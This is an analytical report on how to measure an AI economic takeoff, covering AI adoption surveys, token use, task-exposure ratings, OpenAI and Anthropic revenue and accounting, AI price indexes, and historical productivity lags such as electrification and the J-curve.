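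Many people also spend only a modest amount of time using AI. In the November 2025 survey of American executives, 35% said they used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask workers how much time AI saves them. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) shows these savings rising from 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. For a 40-hour week, that is about 52 minutes per worker, averaged over users and non-users. This figure is less reliable than the one for days of use because people have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

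Company records show much faster growth. *How Organizations Use AI* finds that the number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Among firms that already had the product in June 2025, it rose almost fourfold, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers. Use accelerated in early 2026 at firms that had joined at different times, which suggests that the cause was something that affected all of them, such as a better product, and not just each firm's growing experience.

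Surveys of how often people use AI would miss most of this growth, because someone who already uses it every day can't move into a higher category, even if they go from one question a day to a hundred. Token counts have no such limit, though longer answers can inflate them.

### Who uses it most?

Within firms, the largest groups of users send fewer messages per person than some smaller groups. Six months after an average firm adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, managers and directors made up about 24% of its weekly users and early-career workers only 7%. But early-career workers each sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. *How Organizations Use AI* can't show which group is most likely to use the product, because the records leave out employees who never open it. Message counts are also a poor guide to value,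 since one question from an executive may matter more than 20 from a trainee.

Large American public companies were more likely than small ones to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but they used it less per employee. Weighting adoption rates by employment keeps the many tiny firms from dominating the result, but it treats every employee of an adopting firm as equally exposed to AI and gives the most weight to large firms, where that is least true. Firms also tend to limit AI to a few parts of the business. In the Census Bureau's survey, 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

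Spending is far more unequal than adoption. Kharazian reports that the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026. Firms in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent $10,200, over 600 times as much as the median. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

Spending also understates growth in use when prices are falling. The average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in the month before Kharazian's November update, while businesses' spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the average price fell by that much at both companies, the number of tokens businesses bought rose by more than a quarter in a month. But the average price can also fall because firms switch to cheaper models, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that cheaper models were driving the growth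 in volume in late summer. A larger number of tokens therefore doesn't mean proportionally more useful work.

Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' token use follows the same weekly pattern as spending on company cards, steady through the working week and much lower at weekends. If AI agents were doing much of the work around the clock without direction, businesses would use almost as many tokens on Sundays as on Tuesdays, so people evidently still start most of the work. But the timing doesn't show how much of the work AI does by itself, because an engineer who sets ten agents running on Monday morning and checks the results that evening would produce the same pattern as one who supervises a single agent all day.

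## What share of work tasks has AI taken over?

Economists also divide jobs into tasks and estimate the share that AI affects, because counts of users and tokens don't show how much work AI does. Their estimates vary widely, partly because "taken over" can mean that AI could do a task, that people use AI for it, or that AI does it in place of people because it is cheaper. In the best-known ratings, AI could greatly speed up 15% to 56% of American work tasks. One AI company's records show substantial use in about 8% of tasks. Nobody has directly measured the share of tasks in which AI has replaced people.

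### Tasks AI could do

Most estimates start from O\*NET, a US government database that lists almost 19,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations. Economists usually call a task exposed to AI if raters judge that AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Eloundou, Manning and Mishkin (2023) used human experts and the language model GPT-4 as raters. They estimated that a language model alone could significantly speed up about 15% of tasks, and that software built on such models would raise the share to between 47% and 56%.

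A person may still have to do part of a task that is exposed to AI. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract, the lawyer still has to do the rest of the work.

The range from 15% to 56% comes mainly from how much researchers count tasks that would need extra software. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show how much this choice matters. They had seven language models re-rate every O\*NET task against the AI systems of 2026, then counted the American workers whose occupations scored above 0.5 on a scale from zero to one.

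| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image understanding | Exposed workers, GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Exposed workers, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Based on GPT-4's ratings, the exposed share of workers could be anywhere from 4% to 57%. Researchers usually give half credit, but no data can show that this is the right choice.

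These ratings can't yet show how fast AI's reach is growing. The average task scored 0.35 in 2023 and 0.31 in the new ratings, although AI improved enormously in the three years between them. The score fell because the method changed. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models news and research about each task, facts about the workplace, and instructions to find the step that takes up most of the time. This help lowered the same models' average score from 0.47 to 0.31, a much larger change than the 0.04 fall since 2023. To measure speed, researchers would have to repeat the ratings with the same method, which Mouchel and colleagues have set up their system to do.

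*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a stricter test, closer to Davidson's idea of tasks AI could readily automate. It rates whether existing technology could take over a substantial part of a task from workers at an acceptable quality, reliability and cost. It separately records whether the technology would replace workers and whether AI would be central to that technology, since ordinary software or robots could do many of the tasks.

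### Tasks people use AI for

For the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic matches anonymised conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. This figure is cumulative, so a task counts even if people tried it once and gave up. The figure had barely changed in three months, because almost every task in the new sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

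*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced a stricter measure, observed exposure. A task counts only if Anthropic's records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for it, and it counts for more if people tend to hand it over to Claude completely. According to Mouchel and colleagues, only 7.6% of tasks score above zero.

Observed exposure also leaves out the roughly 45% of tasks that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023. People could use Claude for one of these tasks every day without raising the score. The measure therefore can't show progress on tasks that seemed out of AI's reach in 2023, where a takeoff would be most surprising. It also misses the use of other companies' products, including the specialised services that many lawyers use.

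People sometimes use AI for tasks that it can't greatly speed up. In the new ratings, AI could not halve the time needed for 12% of the tasks with positive observed exposure. AI often helps with a document that is only a small part of the task.

Anthropic also classifies conversations as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, such as translating a document, and as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude, such as by asking it to check their own translation. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% of use in its chat app. By February 2026, the automation share had fallen in both, even though Claude had become more capable.

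This split partly reflects the product people use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical conversation producing a blog post took 13 rounds of messages in its chat and office products but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The split is also little help in describing most individual tasks, because *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) found that automation and augmentation requests were about equally common for most tasks. Automation in this sense doesn't mean that anyone has lost work. For example, a tourist who asks Claude to translate a menu would not otherwise have hired a translator.

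Usage records show how people divide their AI use among tasks, which can differ from how they divide their working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 48.1% of researchers' Claude Code sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their time. *How Organizations Use AI* classified 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages and found that writing, communication and summarising information were the most common uses, but these may not be the tasks that take up the most working time.

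Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than the exposure observed in usage records for their occupations, but lower than the theoretical exposure ratings. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The sample overrepresents computing and mathematics workers, who made up about 30% of respondents but hold only 4% of American jobs.

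### Tasks AI does in place of people

Firms have a reason to replace people with AI when the computing and the human time to check and correct the results cost less than having people do the task. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* builds a model on this rule. Suppose AI takes over half of a firm's work, and checking that half takes a fifth of the time people used to spend doing it. The firm then needs 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% as much labour as before, so AI has replaced 40% of the labour, not 50%.

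Researchers have some direct evidence that AI is replacing human work, but they can't calculate a share of tasks from it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Replacement through reduced hiring is hard to count because a job that a firm never advertises leaves no record. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in exposed occupations since late 2022, and only tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people for those occupations.

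Payroll data are no clearer. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses through early 2026. This could mean AI has had no effect on jobs, but the paper's model predicts the same result if AI spreads gradually, with total paid hours falling by only about a quarter of a percent before they recover.

Earlier forms of AI seem to have replaced some labour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a study of exposure to AI between 2010 and 2023, found that demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. The losses were smaller when an occupation's exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could move their effort to the others.

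Counting the hours AI works can greatly exaggerate how much human work it has replaced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. If all hours counted equally, AI would be doing 86% of the work. But many of those hours probably go into work that Anthropic would never have paid people to do. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic was still hiring, although a smaller share of the openings were for junior technical staff.

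American workers think AI saves them 2.2% of their total work hours, which is the closest thing to an economy-wide estimate of the share of tasks AI has taken over. But this doesn't measure replacement, because people may spend the saved time on more of the same work.

### Counting tasks, hours or wages

Even if researchers agreed on which tasks AI does, they could disagree about what share of work those tasks make up. Suppose an accounts office divides its work into ten tasks and AI takes over six, mostly routine ones that junior staff used to do. The table shows the office's weekly hours and wages before it adopted AI.

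| | Tasks | Hours | Hourly pay | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI takes over | 6 | 30 | $35 | $1,050 |
| Work people still do | 4 | 70 | $60 | $4,200 |
| AI's share | 60% | 30% | | 20% |

Depending on the measure, AI has taken over 60% of the tasks on the list, 30% of the hours or 20% of the wage bill. The share of tasks is the least meaningful because it depends on how finely someone divided the job. If the list split "enter invoices" into three tasks, AI would be doing eight out of 12, or 67%, without doing any more work. The share of hours shows how much labour AI could free up. The share of wages is a better guide to the economic value of the work, and is closest to Davidson's method of weighting tasks.

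Weighting can make a large difference in real occupations too. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared the share of tasks exposed to AI with the share of working time spent on those tasks in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*.

| Occupation | Tasks exposed | Working time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

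AI could help massage therapists write treatment plans and keep records, but therapists spend most of their time on other things. Actuaries have fewer exposed tasks, but these include analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which fill most of their day. Weighting tasks by time replaced 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs.

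The time estimates are uncertain. O\*NET records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, then calculated durations that would add up to a seven-hour day. They checked the resulting order of tasks against the judgements of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. The order matched the workers' judgements about as well as individual workers agreed with the group, but a correct order doesn't show that the estimated hours are right.

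Weighting by pay lowers AI's share in the accounts office, but it would probably raise that share across the American economy. In Mouchel and colleagues' new ratings, AI exposure averages 0.49 among the best-paid fifth of workers and 0.13 among the worst-paid fifth.

### New tasks and old lists

A list of tasks goes out of date as new kinds of work appear and old ones disappear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites an estimate that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. A researcher using a list from 1940 would miss much of the work people do now.

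Suppose a list covers 100 hours of work. AI takes over 40 of them, and people spend the time they save on 40 hours of new tasks. AI's share of the old list is 40%. Its share of an updated list is 40 out of 140 hours, or 29%, if we count each task AI does as the hours people used to need for it. If 20 hours of AI's tasks later become unnecessary, its share of the updated list falls to 20 out of 120 hours, or 17%, but its share of the old list stays at 40%.

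A fixed list therefore overstates AI's share over time, as long as people do most of the new work. AI may also do some new tasks from the start, such as reading an archive of contracts that no firm would have paid lawyers to read. If most new work were like this, a fixed list would understate AI's share.

Forecasts often use a fixed list of tasks, which makes them easy to misread. In the most extreme scenario of Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Its share of all cognitive work in 2030 could be different, because people might spend much of their time on tasks that don't exist yet. Davidson's measure has the same limitation, because it weights tasks by their economic value in a single past year.

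### Epoch AI's 10% starting value

Models of AI's economic effects need a starting value for automation, but nobody has measured one. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI automation could affect the world economy, starts in 2025 with 10% of tasks automated. The paper describes this figure both as the share of tasks that can be automated and as the share that already are, although these could be very different. Epoch AI estimated the figure indirectly, using two methods.

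One estimate starts from spending on computing, which rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. According to the model's equations, computing would have that share if it had automated about 10% of tasks. But the 10% figure depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Even for the easiest tasks, Epoch AI's range for this runs from a hundredth of its central estimate to 100 times that estimate.

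The other route uses a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared the work that automation took from people with the new work that people gained. They found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. This is the change over those 30 years, not the total share of tasks automated by 2017.

The two methods give the same number, but they measure different things, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. Neither uses data on modern language models. Epoch AI calls the starting value a latent variable that only loosely corresponds to the share of automated tasks, and allows a range of 5% to 20%. It chose a value above zero partly so that computing power would have some economic value when the simulation begins.

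This uncertainty is large enough to change the estimated start date of a takeoff. If the true value was 20% and Davidson's measure used the same definition, his takeoff would already have begun by 2025. If it was 5%, the share would still have had to quadruple to reach his 20% starting mark. Davidson's 2023 estimate of below 1% was for AI alone, whereas Epoch AI's evidence covers decades of ordinary software and machinery.

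### Bottlenecks and the last tasks

A share of work also has to be converted into an effect on output. Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI can speed up research, also applies to other work:

output per hour of labour = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of work time that AI automates, and s is the factor by which AI reduces the human time needed for that part of the work. Output per hour starts at 1. The formula assumes that workers move to the remaining tasks and that the firm still needs every task in the same proportions.

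| Share of work time automated | s = 2 | s = 10 | No human time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | No limit |

Automating half of the work can at most double output, and automating 90% can at most raise it tenfold, because people still have to do the rest. The model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* gives the same result, where 1/s is the number of hours people spend checking each hour's worth of automated work. If checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, s is 10, even if the AI finishes its part in a second.

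The formula underestimates the gain in output if people can do more of the tasks that AI makes cheaper and fewer of the others. For example, a firm might replace some sales visits with many more personalised emails. *GATE* includes a case in which unlimited labour on a third of tasks raises output 2.25-fold, compared with 1.5-fold in the formula above. The result depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Output rises by only 8% with the least flexible setting the model allows, and 7.6-fold with the most flexible.

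Under the bottleneck formula, equal increases in the automated share raise output by very different amounts. If the automated work needs no human time, going from 20% to 30% raises output per hour by 14%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Maximum output doubles each time AI halves the share of work left to people, so going from 20% to 60% also doubles it.

This makes the time from 20% to 100% an incomplete measure of takeoff. Suppose that in one scenario AI goes from 20% to 90% in one year and takes three more years to reach 100%. In a second scenario, it takes three years to reach 60% and one more to reach 100%. Both takeoffs last four years, but output per hour could be up to ten times its original level after one year in the first scenario, and at most 2.5 times that level after three years in the second. Recording when AI reaches 60%, 80% and 90% would distinguish the two. Starting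 from 20%, the maximum output per hour doubles at each of these marks.

Those later marks would also require much more precise estimates than anyone has now. Mistaking 20% for 25% changes the estimated maximum output by only 7%, but mistaking 90% for 95% doubles it. The exposure ratings changed by 15 points when researchers gave the same models different instructions.

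## What does AI companies' revenue show?

AI companies' revenue reflects what customers decide to pay, and the companies already have to record it, whereas estimates of how much work AI can do depend on who rates the tasks and how.

### Why forecasters watch revenue

An AI company's revenue is its number of customers multiplied by the average use per customer and the price per unit of use. It therefore reflects both the adopter share and intensity of use, which surveys usually measure separately. Revenue tracks use especially closely at Anthropic, where about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they consume (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Under this pricing, a law firm that doubles its use of Claude pays roughly twice as much, even if no new employees get access. Many of these customers can cut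 back or leave with little or no notice, so revenue would also fall quickly if they stopped finding AI useful.

Revenue figures are frequent, too. Anthropic has published quarterly results as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and journalists often report annualised revenue (revenue over a recent period, scaled up to a full year). *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

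The August total is about a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would approach today's world output in about six years. You and Bye don't think this is a reasonable forecast, but they point out that within those six years, either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

Revenue can grow because AI gets better or because more people find uses for existing AI. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, considers new models the key to growth, because models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. That figure is weak evidence about what drives growth. Anthropic's customers on OpenRouter moved to its newest model within two months, and switching that fast would produce the same 80% even if customers spent no more in total.

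### Which months to compare

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth rates over different periods are easier to compare as doubling times:

doubling time = length of period × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

The last column of the table shows what Anthropic's quarterly revenue would be in the third quarter of 2027 if each pace continued.

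| Period | Growth | Doubling time | Revenue a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to the third quarter | 12-fold | 3.3 months | $206 billion |
| First to second quarter | 144% | 2.3 months | $603 billion |
| Second to third quarter | 47% | 5.4 months | $79 billion |

The highest projection is more than seven times the lowest, although all three use the same company's accounts.

The latest quarter isn't necessarily the best guide. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's recent models and to strong competition from OpenAI. Those problems could move spending from Anthropic to OpenAI without changing the total. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter every year, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth.

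Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Based on You and Bye's figures, the companies' combined revenue doubled about every seven months in 2024, every five and a half months in 2025 and every four months in 2026 up to August. Growth may have slowed within 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, but the dates and amounts are too uncertain to tell.

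Epoch AI once suggested that Anthropic's growth might be slowing, because its revenue had grown 10-fold a year since reaching $1 billion but only 7-fold a year since July 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. You and Bye think coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a burst of demand, as ChatGPT did three years earlier. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023 and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. If revenue grows in a series of S-curves like these, a slowdown could mean that AI is maturing or only that the next popular product isn't ready.

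Quarterly totals also don't show how revenue changed within the quarter. Anthropic's $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, but its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. If both figures are right, revenue grew fairly little in August and September, and much of the 47% increase comes from growth that had happened by July.

### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October, they reported about $50 billion. The business had not shrunk, but the two figures treated sales through partners differently, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross accounting.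 OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partner sales, recording only its own share. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure so that they could compare the two companies.

Mixing the two accounting methods can exaggerate growth. You and Bye put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August, using net accounting. Comparing that with September's $70 billion gives a rise of up to 75% in about a month, but the increase on a consistent basis was at most 25%. The Census Bureau's change of question created a similar false jump in business adoption.

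Net revenue can also change when use does not. Suppose a cloud provider keeps $30 of every $100 customers spend on an AI company's service through it. If a customer switches from buying directly from the AI company to buying the same service through the cloud provider, the AI company's net revenue from that customer falls by 30%, but its gross revenue stays the same. Gross revenue is therefore the better measure of use, while net revenue is closer to what the company can spend on computing power and staff. The $105 billion total for the two companies adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue, so it fits neither purpose exactly.

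### Counting the same sale twice

Adding up revenue across the industry also counts some spending more than once, because AI companies, cloud providers and software firms sell to one another. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for software that uses AI to process claims. The software firm pays a cloud provider $50 for access to a model, and the cloud provider pays the model's developer $40. The three sellers report a total of $190 in AI revenue, although the insurer spent only $100. Counting only what each seller keeps after paying its suppliers gives the correct total of $100 ($50 + $10 + $40).

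You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that removes this duplication. It puts the annualised revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion in June 2026.

Double counting affects measured growth only when the pattern of sales changes. If the software firm had previously run its own model, the industry would have reported $100 in revenue. Buying one from another company raises the reported total to $190, even if the insurer's software does the same work as before.

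### The price of light and the price of AI

Revenue is price times quantity, so use can grow much faster than revenue when prices fall. If revenue triples while the price of a fixed service falls tenfold, use has risen thirtyfold. But the price of a fixed service is hard to measure when the product keeps changing.

The economist William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s how large the error can be. He studied the price of light itself instead of the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity. He estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which an old 60-watt bulb gives in about an hour and a quarter, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Conventional price indices for lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period, because they left out most of the savings when people switched to a more efficient source. Nordhaus calculated a quality-adjusted price, which is the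 price of a fixed amount of service after allowing for improvement in the product.

AI price indexes have the same problem. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that an index that follows each model's own list price fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Most of the improvement came from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpassed, which such an index doesn't measure. Zhu therefore estimated each model's capability from its test scores and calculated how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

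This estimate depends on how much better one model is than another, which is harder to measure than their ranking. When Zhu removed six tests that models might have seen in training, the ranking of models barely changed. But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling errors in the capability scores, the estimated price fall became much slower.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a far larger figure. It finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score over time on five tests of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one of Roodman's examples. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, cost about 30 cents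 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, so the example is extreme even compared with Roodman's 13-fold figure. Another study that Zhu cites found falls of between nine- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Roodman and Zhu disagree largely because Roodman tracks the best bargain available at each date, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. For a firm that always switches to the cheapest adequate model, prices would fall at roughly Roodman's rate. A firm that always buys the best model might pay as much per token as last year but get better answers.

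Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.6-fold during 2025. Multiplying that by the factor by which prices fell gives the growth in use, and the table shows how much the result depends on that factor.

| Price measure | Fall in price per year | Implied growth in use |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own list price (Zhu) | 1.07-fold | 5-fold |
| Price per token at equal capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
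| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman) | 13-fold | 60-fold |

The 60-fold figure is almost certainly too high as a measure of useful work, because many customers don't buy the cheapest adequate model. Quality adjustment can also overstate what customers gain. If a firm switches to a much more capable model to write the same weekly report, its quality-adjusted use rises even though it still produces one report a week.

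The price of a completed task would be more useful than the price of a token, since a model with cheap tokens may need far more of them to do the same task. Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task had fallen. However, Zhu had data on only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Roodman's data, which is too few to test Roodman's result.

Prices also don't fall steadily. Half of the total decline in Zhu's main index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models went on sale. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. If the index is accurate, the rise in the two companies' revenue during those seven months came almost entirely from more use.

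### Benefits that nobody pays for

Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot but gets it for $20 gains $30 a month. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and revenue doesn't include it. If the same person uses an equally good free chatbot instead, the surplus is $50 and the revenue is zero.

This gap is probably large for ChatGPT, since only about one in twelve of its weekly users pays. Improvements to the free version can widen the gap. When OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, free users could do more without paying, and some subscribers may have decided they no longer needed to pay. Economists can estimate consumer surplus by offering people money to give up a service for a month, but they would have to repeat such a study often to measure how fast AI's benefits are growing.

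### When revenue would mislead most

Measured by revenue, a takeoff could look much smaller than it was if much of the AI in use were free. Many Chinese laboratories let anyone download their models and run them without paying the developer. The researchers You and Bye report that every dedicated AI developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had annualised revenue below $1 billion in the latest figures, from late 2025 or 2026. Some of these developers' models may do far more work than their revenue suggests.

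A price war could have the same effect among companies that charge. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) describes how OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026. Customers then had to use five times as many tokens for Luna's revenue to stay the same. Woolf notes that at the old price, Luna would have compared badly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If several companies had almost equally good AI during a takeoff, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running it. Revenue might then level off while AI took over more work.

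However, price cuts explain little of the recent slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

Revenue would be least useful if a laboratory kept its best AI for its own research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, but a company earns no revenue when its own staff use its models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. The larger figure includes the cost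 of training new models, so it doesn't show how much work AI does inside the company.

Computing power that a company uses for research can't also serve customers. If AI became good enough to speed up research greatly, a company might move computing power from customers to research, and its revenue growth would slow just as a takeoff began. Outsiders looking only at revenue could mistake the slowdown for weak demand.

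Such a company would still have to pay its bills. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate it could go about two years without selling anything, which is longer than the year and a half the AI Futures Project expects a takeoff to last. In practice the money would run out sooner, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

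## When would a takeoff show in output and productivity figures?

Even if AI companies' revenue keeps multiplying, national output may take years to respond, because customers usually have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. Economists look for the response in output, in labour productivity (output per hour of work) and in total factor productivity, a measure of overall efficiency calculated from the output growth that increases in labour and capital can't explain.

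### Why electric motors took 40 years to raise productivity

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow said that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David compared this puzzle with the early years of electricity. According to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Devine (1983) estimates that motors supplied about 78% of factory power in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

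Factories that did install motors often kept their old shafts and belts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to the cost of replacing plants that still worked, and partly to the price of electricity from central power stations, which did not fall much until after about 1914. Factories built in the 1920s, with a motor on each machine, had no overhead shafts to support, so they could be lighter and only one storey high. Materials moved through them faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

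Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, but productivity across the whole private economy rose by only about 2% a year over the decade. Even this famous surge was small compared with the effects that forecasters expect from an AI takeoff.

Changes in the labour market also contributed to the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. David and Wright think the surge came from the combination of electricity and higher wages. If so, the 40-year delay partly reflects the American labour market of the time, and it would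 be a mistake to treat it as the natural delay for a technology of this kind.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can appear to fall while firms reorganise. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain this as a measurement error. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain its staff, redesign its processes and write new software. Much of the value this work creates is never recorded in the accounts as investment, so the same number of workers appears to produce less.

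Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their normal work to reorganise the firm around AI. The new processes then raise output by 5%.

| Period | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 onwards | 105 | 105 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% and then jumps by 17%, although the employees were never less productive. From year 3, the extra five units are a return on an investment of 20 years of labour. Nobody recorded that investment, so statisticians attribute the gain to higher total factor productivity. A plot of measured productivity over time is roughly J-shaped, dipping and then climbing above its starting level.

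For the whole economy, the error in productivity growth is approximately:

true growth − measured growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the unmeasured investment that accompanies each dollar of measured investment in the technology, s is measured investment as a share of output, and g_I and g_K are the growth rates of investment and of the existing capital stock. Suppose firms spend 1% of output on AI equipment, and every dollar comes with $3 of unmeasured reorganisation. If investment grows by 50% a year and the stock by 30%, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points. If investment later reaches 2% of output but grows by only 10% a year, while the stock still grows by 30%, official figures overstate productivity growth by 1.2 points.

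Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI could explain why American output grew by only 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, down from 2.72% from 2000 to 2007. To account for the whole gap in 2017, firms would have needed about $107 billion of unmeasured investment, or $2.70 to $4.10 for every measured dollar they spent on AI. That ratio is plausible, because an earlier study had found that each dollar of computer investment could add as much as $11.80 to a firm's market value. But AI investment was several times smaller a few years earlier, so it can't explain much of the slowdown in those years. Older technologies had larger effects. After adjusting for unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put total factor productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level.

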